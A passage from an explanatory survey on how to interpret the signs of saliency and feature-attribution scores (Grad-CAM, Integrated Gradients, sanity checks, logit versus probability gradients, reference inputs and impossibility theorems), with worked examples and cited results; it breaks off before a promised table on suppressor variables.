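The simplest way to discard a sign is to take the absolute value or the square, but the result depends on whether this happens before or after averaging. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +2 on one noisy copy of an image and −2 on another. SmoothGrad averages first and gets 0, which stays 0 if the software then displays absolute values. Taking absolute values first gives 2. SquareGrad averages the squares and gets 4, and VarGrad, which computes the variance across copies, also gets 4. A pixel with an unstable sign therefore looks unimportant when averaging comes first, but important under the other three calculations.

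According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients because they come from features that reduce the activation of the neuron being visualised.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. It gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight wₖ, the average derivative of the class score over that map, and computes:

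ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM's weights can be negative, so a pattern that lowers the class score can cancel one that raises it. The ReLU then sets any negative total to zero. Grad-CAM++ applies the ReLU earlier, to the individual derivatives, so no negative terms remain to cancel the positive ones.

*Abs-CAM* (Zeng, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the derivatives in Grad-CAM with their absolute values before averaging. A second stage multiplies the resulting map by the image, runs the network on the product, and uses the class probability to reweight the map. On an insertion test (higher is better) with 5,500 photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.463 and the full method scored 0.495. The first stage alone scored 0.471, so only about a quarter of the improvement came from the absolute values.

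XRAI scores regions instead of single pixels. It averages the pixel scores in each region, so alternating signs offset each other. For example, four pixels with scores of +3, −2, +3 and −2 average +0.5. A region can still have a negative score, so XRAI ignores the sign only for individual pixels.

### Three readings of a negative gradient

People who discard negative gradients do not agree on what they are discarding. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, collect three readings from earlier work:

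- A negative gradient is not about the class being explained. Guided Backpropagation attributes it to neurons that are inactive for that class, Grad-CAM to other categories in the image, and XRAI to competing classes.
- Its meaning depends on the data, as in the colour argument. Huang and Liu also place DeepLIFT here, because it considers positive and negative contributions separately.
- It marks pixels that matter for the class, just as a positive gradient does. One study they cite suggests that negative gradients form around important features and complete the picture that positive ones give.

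Huang and Liu favour the last reading. Their own method averages absolute gradients over 20 noisy copies and gives less weight to pixels whose gradient varies little across copies. To test the role of the sign, they also modified five existing methods to use only the positive gradients, only the negative ones, or the absolute values. The table gives each version's result divided by that of the unmodified method, averaged over the five methods. Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.

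| Images and test | Positive only | Negative only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, deletion | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet photographs, insertion | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Skin lesions, deletion | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Skin lesions, insertion | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Photographs of places, deletion | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Photographs of places, insertion | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

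Maps made only of negative gradients were just 2 per cent worse than the original maps at insertion, which is hard to explain if negative gradients have nothing to do with the class. But positive gradients did better than negative ones in every row, which suggests that the sign carries some information. The experiment does not clearly favour ignoring the sign, because absolute values did best on every insertion test but worse than positive gradients on every deletion test.

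### Maps that ignore the class

Discarding signs can produce a heatmap that looks convincing but is the same whichever class it is meant to explain. Suppose one feature map in Grad-CAM responds to whiskers and another to floppy ears. Their weights are +2 and −1 for "cat", and −2 and +1 for "dog", so Grad-CAM highlights the whiskers for "cat" and the ears for "dog". Taking absolute values makes the weights 2 and 1 for both classes, so the two heatmaps are identical.

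Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, measured this effect on VGG-16, an image classifier. For each photograph, they made one map for the highest-scoring class and one for the lowest-scoring class, and computed a rank correlation between the outlines in the two maps. A correlation near 1 means that the map hardly depends on the class. They compared methods that pass on only positive information with versions that use both signs:

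| Method that uses both signs | Correlation | Positive-only counterpart | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.03 | Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0.69 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 |
| LRP with all weights | 0.59 | LRP with positive weights only | 0.99 |
| RectGrad, modified | 0.72 | RectGrad | 0.99 |

RectGrad is a variant of Guided Backpropagation that passes back only contributions above a threshold. LRP with positive weights only is equivalent to the Deep Taylor rule, which leaves out counter-evidence on principle, so Deep Taylor is among the methods whose maps barely changed with the class. In earlier layers, Grad-CAM with absolute values reached 0.94 to 0.99.

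A second test used photographs that contain several kinds of object. When each object had its own map, Grad-CAM's highest value fell on the right object 74.1 per cent of the time. When Khakzar and colleagues used the map for the top class to locate every object, accuracy fell to 48.9 per cent, as it should if the map depends on the class. With absolute values, accuracy fell only from 60.4 to 58.1 per cent.

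Some uses of absolute values did less damage. Maps made by summing a layer's absolute gradients, without weighting them by the activations, had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43, no higher than those for the plain signed gradient. Khakzar and colleagues note that the signed methods still produced similar-looking maps for different classes on many images.

Taking absolute values always removes information about the class when a network chooses between two classes and the score explains a probability. The probability of "dog" is then 1 minus the probability of "cat", so the two gradients are equal and opposite at every pixel, and their absolute values are the same. A map of absolute values may show which pixels the decision is sensitive to, but only the sign can show which class they favour.

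### Networks with random weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that many heatmaps hardly changed. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and at each stage measured the Spearman correlation between the new heatmap and the original. This correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

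Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the result came from taking absolute values and including pixels whose score could not change. About 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST image are black. With a black image as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives all of them a score of zero in any network. When pixels are ranked by absolute value, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps. Even if only half of the pixels were shared zeros and the rest had random positive scores, the two rankings would have a correlation above 0.8.

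Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to 0.0 as they randomised the network. When they took absolute values and excluded the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. They traced the remaining correlation to the input, because each pixel's score includes its distance from the reference as a factor, and that distance is the same in the original and randomised networks. When they multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors and took absolute values, the correlation between the results was 0.424.

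In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues expanded the study and reported results with and without absolute values. On Inception V3, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the correlation of absolute values remained high. The correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation hardly changed throughout the test.

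Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. The heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input differed from those for a network trained on the true labels mainly in their signs. The shape of the digit was still visible, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

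These results show that absolute values can hide a difference between a trained and an untrained network, but not that the trained network's signs are correct. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of uncorrelated noise score best on the test. If signs changed at random whenever anything in the network changed, their correlation would also fall to zero. The test therefore cannot distinguish signs that depend on what the network has learned from unstable signs, and people discarded signs because of that instability.

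Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output respond to it, so its score should stay near zero. In their experiment on VGG-16, lakes and grass were irrelevant before and after randomisation, while faces and hats stayed relevant. Absolute-value maps should therefore remain partly similar, because they reflect where the lower layers detect patterns. The upper layers determine whether a pattern counts for or against a class, which may be why the signs change first.

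The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained networks to classify only one of them. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity checks. Sarpong and Commey treat passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient for a method to be informative.

### The sign at one step and the sign of the final score

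ERIG, the method introduced in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keeps one sign and discards another. It follows the same straight line as Integrated Gradients. At each step, it takes the gradient gᵢ of every feature, squares it, and turns the squares into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the largest gradients. ERIG then multiplies each weight by the change in the output during that step and adds up the results over all steps. Squaring removes the sign of the gradient, but the output can rise or fall, so the score can be positive or negative.

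The reason for this choice, given in an appendix, is that the sign of a gradient at one point on the path applies only to that point and may be different a little further along. The sign of the final score is meaningful because it shows whether the feature mattered more while the output was rising or while it was falling.

The researchers tested the argument with a signed variant of ERIG, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. On all six networks, the variant's maps overlapped better with the outline of the object, scoring 0.18 to 0.25 compared with 0.11 to 0.16 for ERIG. But the variant's maps were worse at picking out the pixels that affect the output. On ResNet101, the insertion score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, and the deletion score, where lower is better, rose from 0.33 to 0.70. The variant was also less stable when the image changed slightly.

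According to the appendix, this happens because gradients on the object tend to keep the same sign along the path, while those on the background alternate in sign and cancel. If so, the sign at each step is not purely random, because random signs would cancel on the object too and the overlap would not improve.

The variant is also a poor substitute for Integrated Gradients, which had a deletion score of 0.39 on the same network. One reason may be that the variant reverses the signs whenever the output falls. If f = a − 2b and both features rise from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, because a raises it by 1 and b lowers it by 2. The gradient of b and the change in output are both negative, so their product gives b a positive score. The gradient of a is positive, so a gets a negative score even though it raised the output.

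ERIG's final sign has a similar limitation. At each step, every feature gets a share of the same change in output, so all the shares have the same sign. For f = 2a − b, again with both features rising from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. With τ = 3, the value used in most of the experiments, the ERIG scores are +0.73 for a and +0.27 for b. The Integrated Gradients scores are +2 and −1. Setting b back to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2, so b is counter-evidence relative to zero, yet its ERIG score is positive.

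## The case that a sign holds only for a chosen output and reference input

A feature may count against an output when compared with zero but count for it when compared with another value, so the third view interprets every sign only relative to a stated output and reference input. The best support for this view comes from cases where the sign flips even though the network still classifies every input the same way.

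### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a single logit can therefore be almost anything. Write sₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its probability, and add the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit:

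exp(sₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(sₖ) / [exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = pₖ

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities, the predicted class and the training loss stay the same. But the derivative of every logit changes by the derivative of g, and g can be any function. If the logit for "cat" has a derivative of +2 with respect to a pixel x, adding g = −5x to every logit changes that derivative to −3. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

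Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a standard photograph classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added it to every logit. Grad-CAM maps for the logits then highlighted the top left corner, for both the soccer ball and maze classes. The maps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the extra term, because it has no effect on the loss. For the same reason, Lerma and Lucas think something similar could arise in a network by accident.

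Yet the logit gradients of ordinary networks often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits also form a rough model of what each class looks like, with exp(sₖ) roughly proportional to how common an image is among images of class k. A positive derivative would then mean that brightening the pixel makes the image more typical of the class. In their experiments, training a network so that this model fitted real images better improved the gradients, and making the fit worse degraded them. If they are right, the sign of a logit score does have a meaning for a single class, but the same feature can make an image more typical of cats and even more typical of foxes.

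### A feature that raises the logit and lowers the probability

Suppose a network chooses between cat, fox and dog, and the feature is a pair of pointed ears:

| | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the ears | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the ears | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability without the ears | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probability with the ears | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The ears raise the logit for "cat" by 0.5 but lower its probability from 0.69 to 0.47, so their occlusion score is +0.5 for the logit and −0.22 for the probability. The ears are a weak positive contributor to "cat" in the terms of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*.

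The theorem behind the term is easiest to follow through the odds of the class, exp(sₖ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the other classes. If the feature adds ξₖ to the logit of class k, it multiplies the top of this fraction by exp(ξₖ). It multiplies the bottom by the average of exp(ξⱼ) over the other classes, weighted by their probabilities without the feature. The probability of class k falls whenever the first factor is smaller than the second:

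exp(ξₖ) < weighted average of exp(ξⱼ) over the other classes

For the ears, the left side is exp(0.5) = 1.65. Fox and dog are equally likely without the ears, so the right side is the plain average of exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(0) = 1, which is 4.19. The ears would have to raise the "cat" logit by more than 1.43 to make "cat" more probable.

The theorem concerns the network's own behaviour, so it holds whatever method computes the scores. Negative scores on the object's pixels are therefore not necessarily mistakes. The paper uses this to explain some puzzling results of retraining tests.

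A feature can also lower a class's probability without changing that class's logit. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) applied Integrated Gradients to a photograph of a cat and a dog to explain the class "cat". The scores summed to a positive number around the cat and a negative number around the dog. The dog's pixels need not have lowered the "cat" logit, because raising the "dog" logit is enough to make "cat" less probable. The negative scores may therefore reflect evidence for something else rather than evidence that there is no cat.

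### Scores that compare one class with another

Contrastive scores explain why the network favours one class over a chosen rival. Shrikumar and colleagues computed such a score by subtracting a pixel's score for the digit 3 from its score for the digit 8. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applies the idea to LRP. On a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, plain LRP produced almost the same map for both classes, with both animals visible. The contrastive version showed only the animal that matched each class.

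When there are many rivals, someone has to decide how to combine them. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways. Max contrast subtracts the feature's score for the strongest rival, and mean contrast subtracts its average score for all the rivals. Their own proposal, weighted contrast, gives more weight to the more probable rivals:

φₖ − Σ αⱼφⱼ, summed over the other classes, where αⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₖ)

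Here φₖ is the feature's score for the logit of class k. If we use the change in each logit as φₖ, the ears' score for "cat" is −1.5 under max contrast, −0.5 under mean contrast, −1.26 under weighted contrast, and +0.5 against "dog" alone. Adding the same function g to every logit changes none of these numbers, because g cancels in the subtraction.

Wang and Wang show that weighted contrast amounts to explaining the probability. For the plain gradient, the relation is:

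∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ(1 − pₖ) · [∂sₖ/∂x − Σ αⱼ ∂sⱼ/∂x]

The factor in front is positive, so both sides have the same sign. The same relation holds for gradient times input, and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) expresses the Grad-CAM result as a probability-weighted sum of the differences between the map for one class and the map for each other class. The relation is less simple for Integrated Gradients because the weights αⱼ change along the path from the reference to the input.

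To compare the two outputs, Wang and Wang took photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels with positive scores for a class, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on a set of bird photographs as probabilities relative to the top two classes only, so 0.5 is a tie.

| Class explained | Before blurring | Pixels kept | Scores for the logit | Scores for the probability |
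|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.710 | Positive | 0.752 | 0.845 |
| Most likely | 0.710 | Negative | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Second most likely | 0.290 | Positive | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Second most likely | 0.290 | Negative | 0.418 | 0.137 |

The signs of the logit scores were nearly useless for the second class. Keeping only the pixels with negative scores raised the class's relative probability slightly more than keeping only those with positive scores. Part of the rise probably occurred because blurring so much of a bird pushes any close decision towards a tie. But selecting pixels by their scores for the probability moved the result far past a tie in the right direction, so those scores must carry information that the logit scores lack.

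Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the comparison, blurring the same number of pixels for both kinds of score. For the second class, the scores for the logit gave 0.461 with the positive pixels and 0.402 with the negative ones, while the scores for the probability gave 0.759 and 0.199.

They also repeated an experiment that uses only the signs of the gradient, increasing each pixel's value if its gradient is positive and decreasing it if negative, by an amount too small to see. Across nine networks, following the signs of weighted or max contrast raised the probability of the correct class and the accuracy. Following the signs of the logit gradient raised the logit instead. Each set of signs correctly showed how to raise its own output, but a high logit did not guarantee a high probability.

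### How the reference input changes the sign

Integrated Gradients scores depend on the reference input. For an image of a black beetle on a bright background, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that a black reference gave the beetle's dark centre no score and highlighted the background instead. This happens because the method always gives a score of zero to a pixel that matches the reference.

For a dark grey pixel, the choice of reference can reverse the sign. Suppose black is 0, white is 1, the pixel's brightness is 0.3, and the network's beetle output falls at a constant rate of 2 as the pixel gets brighter. The pixel's score is 0.3 × −2 = −0.6 with a black reference and (0.3 − 1) × −2 = +1.4 with a white one. Both scores are correct, because the pixel lowers the beetle output compared with a black pixel and raises it compared with a white one. In a real network the average slope differs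 between the two paths, but the scores still have opposite signs whenever the two slopes have the same sign.

Saying that the reference is "zero" may not be enough either. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make the same predictions for handwritten digits. In one, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in the other from −1 to 0. The gradients are the same in both, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference give different scores. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so gradient times input gives a grey pixel opposite signs in the two networks. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for both when the reference is a black image in each.

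The right comparison depends on what someone wants to know. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts health risk from blood sugar and other features. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it is a strange way to represent missing information. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.9 at a level of 0, 0.1 at a healthy level of 90 and 0.4 at a patient's level of 200, with everything else fixed. The patient's level lowers the predicted risk by 0.5 relative to 0 but raises it by 0.3 relative to 90. A doctor would surely want the comparison with 90.

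Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that contains no signal, such as a black image for object recognition or an all-zero word vector for text. Other common choices are a blurred copy of the image and random noise. But a blurred reference favours fine detail, and a single random image can match the input at some pixels by chance, which gives those pixels scores near zero.

### Averaging over references

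One remedy is to average the scores over many references. Expected gradients, a method from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), averages Integrated Gradients over references drawn from the training data, so no single colour is unimportant by definition. The scores then sum to the output minus the average output over the references. A positive score means that, on average, the feature's actual value raised the output compared with its values in the data.

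Averaging scores over several references can hide disagreement among them. If nine references in ten have a blood sugar of 90 and the tenth has a missing value recorded as 0, the patient's average score is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.22. The sign is now the useful one, but it doesn't show that the tenth reference gives a negative score.

Averaging scores over several references can also just change which pixels are wrongly scored zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues combine a black reference (0) and a white one (1) because a pixel's absolute distances from the two always add up to 1. But the score depends on the signed distances, which are x and x − 1 for a pixel of value x. These cancel at x = 0.5, so if the slope is constant, a mid-grey pixel gets a score of zero.

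*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several reference inputs on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the logit falls. References from the training data and uniform noise beat most of the others, but the article does not name a best reference.

In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend a reference input on the decision boundary, where the network favours no class. They object to the common practice of keeping only the scores' absolute values, because medical researchers need to know which way a feature pushes the prediction. Their method searches for points on the boundary and picks one for each input. They have tested it only on synthetic data.

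Even with such a reference, readers can misread the direction. Morasso and colleagues give the example of a network that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, in which a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, should count towards "healthy". If a patient's hippocampus is smaller than the reference, Integrated Gradients multiplies a negative difference by a positive average slope and gives a negative score for "healthy". The score is negative because this patient's volume is below the reference, and readers have to look at the slope on its own to see that a larger volume would push the prediction towards "healthy".

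Choi and colleagues compute the reference from the network. They first adjust the weights slightly so that the network partly unlearns the image. Then they look for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the altered one does, and use the changed image as the reference. Confidence rises much more steadily along the path from this reference to the image than with ordinary Integrated Gradients, with average rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 on the same six networks. But every image has its own reference, so "relative to the reference" means little to someone who has not seen that reference.

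### Opposing effects that cancel along the path

Fixing the output and the reference input does not always determine the sign. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* gives the example of f = (a − b)², which measures how much two features differ. Take the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). Because a and b are equal everywhere on the straight line from the reference to the input, the output and both derivatives, 2(a − b) and −2(a − b), are 0 along the whole line. The plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients therefore all give both features a score of 0.

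Replacing either a or b with 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has an occlusion score of −1. Replacing both leaves the output at 0. Starting with both at 0, changing a to 1 raises the output by 1, and then changing b to 1 lowers it by 1, so a's score is +1 and b's is −1. Changing b first swaps the scores, and averaging the two orders gives each feature a score of 0. The score for a can therefore be −1, 0 or +1 for the same output, input and reference.

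The paper suggests averaging over several paths to recover such hidden effects, but here the average of the two routes is 0 for both features, which is also their Shapley value. The occlusion scores add up to −2 although the output has not changed, so no method that satisfies completeness can match them. A score of 0 from Integrated Gradients can therefore mean either that a feature does nothing or that its effects cancel.

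### Whether signs are arbitrary or incompletely labelled

The best argument that signs are arbitrary comes from the logits. Two networks can give the same probabilities for every possible input and still give the same pixel scores of opposite sign for the same logit, so their predictions can't show which sign is right. Training doesn't determine the sign either, because adding the same amount to every logit for an input doesn't change the loss. The reference input is another free choice. If nobody can say what the absence of a pixel looks like, a researcher can try several references and keep the one whose heatmap looks best.

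The best reply is that a quantity can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. About 20 degrees Fahrenheit is the same temperature as −7 degrees Celsius, so the sign depends on the scale, but both readings are meaningful. Once the output, the reference and the way features change are fixed, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same sign. Adding g to the logits can change the sign of a logit score because the score then explains a different output, but it leaves the probability scores unchanged.

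The reply seems right for probabilities and for contrasts between named classes, where the label describes something people care about. It is weaker for a single logit. The label "logit of cat" is precise, but the logit includes a part shared by all the classes' logits, which nobody chose and which has no effect on any decision. A complete label also doesn't make a sign useful. In the blood sugar example, a minus sign relative to a fatal level is correct but could still mislead a doctor.

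### Choosing between logits and probabilities in practice

Software often makes this choice by default, without notifying the user. Wang and Wang point out that image classifiers in the widely used PyTorch library usually come without the softmax step. Popular attribution tools therefore often apply Integrated Gradients to logits, even though Wang and Wang regard it as a way to explain probabilities.

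Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally recommend using gradients of probabilities rather than logits. For a correctly classified input, the gradient of the correct class's probability captures a feature's whole effect on the training loss, whereas the gradient of one logit does not. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which use the gradient at a single input, because the probability's gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain. At a probability of 0.999, for example, the factor pₖ(1 − pₖ) in that gradient is about 0.001.

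They also suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, although it made little visible difference in their first tests. Its gradient has the same sign as the probability's gradient, but also shrinks as the probability approaches 1. The logarithm of the odds avoids this because its gradient is exactly the weighted contrast of the logit gradients, with no shrinking factor.

Other advice on which output to explain depends on the purpose. Wang and Wang find that logits are better for locating an object and probabilities for showing what separates it from other classes, and they want every explanation to state which it uses. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods related to Grad-CAM did better with probabilities and methods related to Integrated Gradients did better with logits, while the results for plain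 gradient methods fluctuated. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy in tests that delete pixels. They argue that a change in the logit may show only that the altered image has become less typical of its class.

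## Whether the sign predicts what happens when a feature changes

Once someone has chosen an output and a reference input, a positive score has a definite meaning, but it may not be the one people need. An applicant whom a bank turns down for a loan wants to know what to change. If the applicant's income gets a positive score for "approve", the score compares the effect of that income with the effect of the reference income. It doesn't show whether a higher income would make approval more likely. That depends on the slope at the applicant's current income, which can differ in sign from the score even in a model with one feature.

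Take a model whose output rises from 0 with a slope of +1 until x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1. At x = 1 the output is 0.6. With a reference of 0, the Integrated Gradients score is:

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

The score is positive because the rise is longer than the fall. But raising x to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.5, and lowering x to 0.9 raises it to 0.7, so the positive sign is the wrong guide to these changes. The sign does match the effect of resetting x to 0, which lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. Any other method that satisfies completeness would give the same score, because with a single feature the score has to equal the difference between those two outputs.

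### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a general result about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so do Shapley values when the averaging over absent features ignores their correlations with the other features, as it does in most software.

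The user in the theorem sees only the scores for one input and tries to infer from them how the output behaves when one feature moves within a small interval around its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The theorem assumes that the reference input, or at least some of the reference data, lies outside this interval. It also assumes that, for any behaviour the user wants to detect, the class of models includes some that behave that way inside the interval and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

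Under these assumptions, every score is compatible with every local behaviour. The proof constructs a model to order. Let the input be 1, the reference 0 and the interval 0.9 to 1.1, and let the output fall with a slope of −1 inside the interval. Now attach a straight line with slope β between 0 and 0.9. By completeness, the score is:

f(1) − f(0) = 0.9β − 0.1

The score is +0.6 when β is 7/9, 0 when β is 1/9, and −0.6 when β is −5/9. In all three models, the output decreases as x increases near x = 1. Adding features that have no effect on the output, or that only add separate terms to it, doesn't change the score of x, because of linearity. If the reference is a whole dataset, f(0) becomes an average over the data, and the same adjustment works.

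It follows that a user can do no better than guess. The model f = 0.6x rises everywhere and also gets a score of +0.6, the same as the model that rises and then falls. Suppose a user who sees +0.6 answers "falling" with probability h. The answer is right with probability h for the falling model and 1 − h for the rising one, and these always sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call the lowest chance of a right answer over all models of one kind the specificity, and the lowest chance over all models of the other kind the sensitivity. Their main theorem is:

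specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and always giving the same answer achieves 1 and 0.

Zero scores are no more reliable than positive ones. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. But the model with β = 1/9 has a score of zero even though its slope is −1.

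The theorem does not apply to some methods and models. For a small enough interval, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that doesn't, whereas a complete and linear method can fail however small the interval, because its score still depends on a distant reference. Linear models are not rich enough for the theorem to apply, and neither are models in which raising a feature never lowers the output. In the latter models, a non-zero Integrated Gradients score reveals the direction to someone who knows whether the feature lies above or below its reference value. Occlusion is not complete, but it has the same limitation as Integrated Gradients because the two methods give the same scores in the constructed models.

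### How often the sign gives the wrong direction

The theorem covers the worst case, but training on real data might favour functions for which the score's sign is more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case for a family of simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the average of xⁿ over the references lies between 0.5 and 1. They prove that the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter but fewer than half of the models.

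When n is 2 and the average of x² is 0.75, the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. For any a between 0.5 and 4, the output is rising but the score is negative, and about 31 per cent of draws fall in that range. This calculation is valid only if the reference values average zero, a condition missing from the proposition. With a single reference of 0.9, the signs would disagree for only about 1 per cent of models.

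The same paper tests networks trained on five tabular datasets (wines, credit applications, chess endings, bacterial proteins and shellfish) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and drew 20 test inputs. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average for the larger values than for the smaller ones. They then predicted "higher" whenever the feature's score exceeded a threshold, and repeated this for 40 thresholds.

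Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method clearly beat guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data are simpler, so a local slope predicts their behavior better. Rounding may also have affected the results, because smaller changes to a feature sometimes left the computed output unchanged.

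Part of the failure would occur even in a linear model, because the test ignores which side of the reference a feature is on. It always counts a positive score as a prediction that raising the feature raises the output. In a linear model with the average as the reference, a feature's score has the same sign as the slope only when its value is above the average, so the test would give nearly random results. With each feature's minimum as the reference, no value lies below it, so the signs would match. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its reference than with the minimum. But both versions were often close to guessing, so the choice of reference cannot be the whole explanation.

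### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. In the one-feature case above, two runs are enough to answer the question, because the output is 0.7 at x = 0.9 and 0.5 at x = 1.1. In their experiments, they determined the true direction the same way, with 20 runs per feature.

They prove a guarantee for a related question, whether a feature affects the output at all. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. The user tries n random changes of up to δ and reports an effect if any of them moves the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm when the feature has no effect, and it detects an effect of size ε with probability:

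1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, so five runs detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting the effect more than 90 per cent of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

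For a loan application with 20 entries, raising and lowering each entry once, one at a time, takes only about 40 runs of the network. Doing the same for each pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph would take about 100,000 runs, and the results would not show what happens when pixels change together. Attribution methods are attractive largely because they avoid this computation.

### Suppressor variables

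Even a sign that correctly predicts how the model responds can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. The standard example comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two recording channels. Channel a picks up a brain signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel b picks up only the disturbance:

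a = signal + noise, b = noise

The best linear model is a − b, because the subtraction removes the noise and leaves the signal. Channel b gets a weight of −1 although it is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Suppose the signal is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise is +2 or −2. The table gives the scores for gradient times input. Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a zero reference give the same scores.

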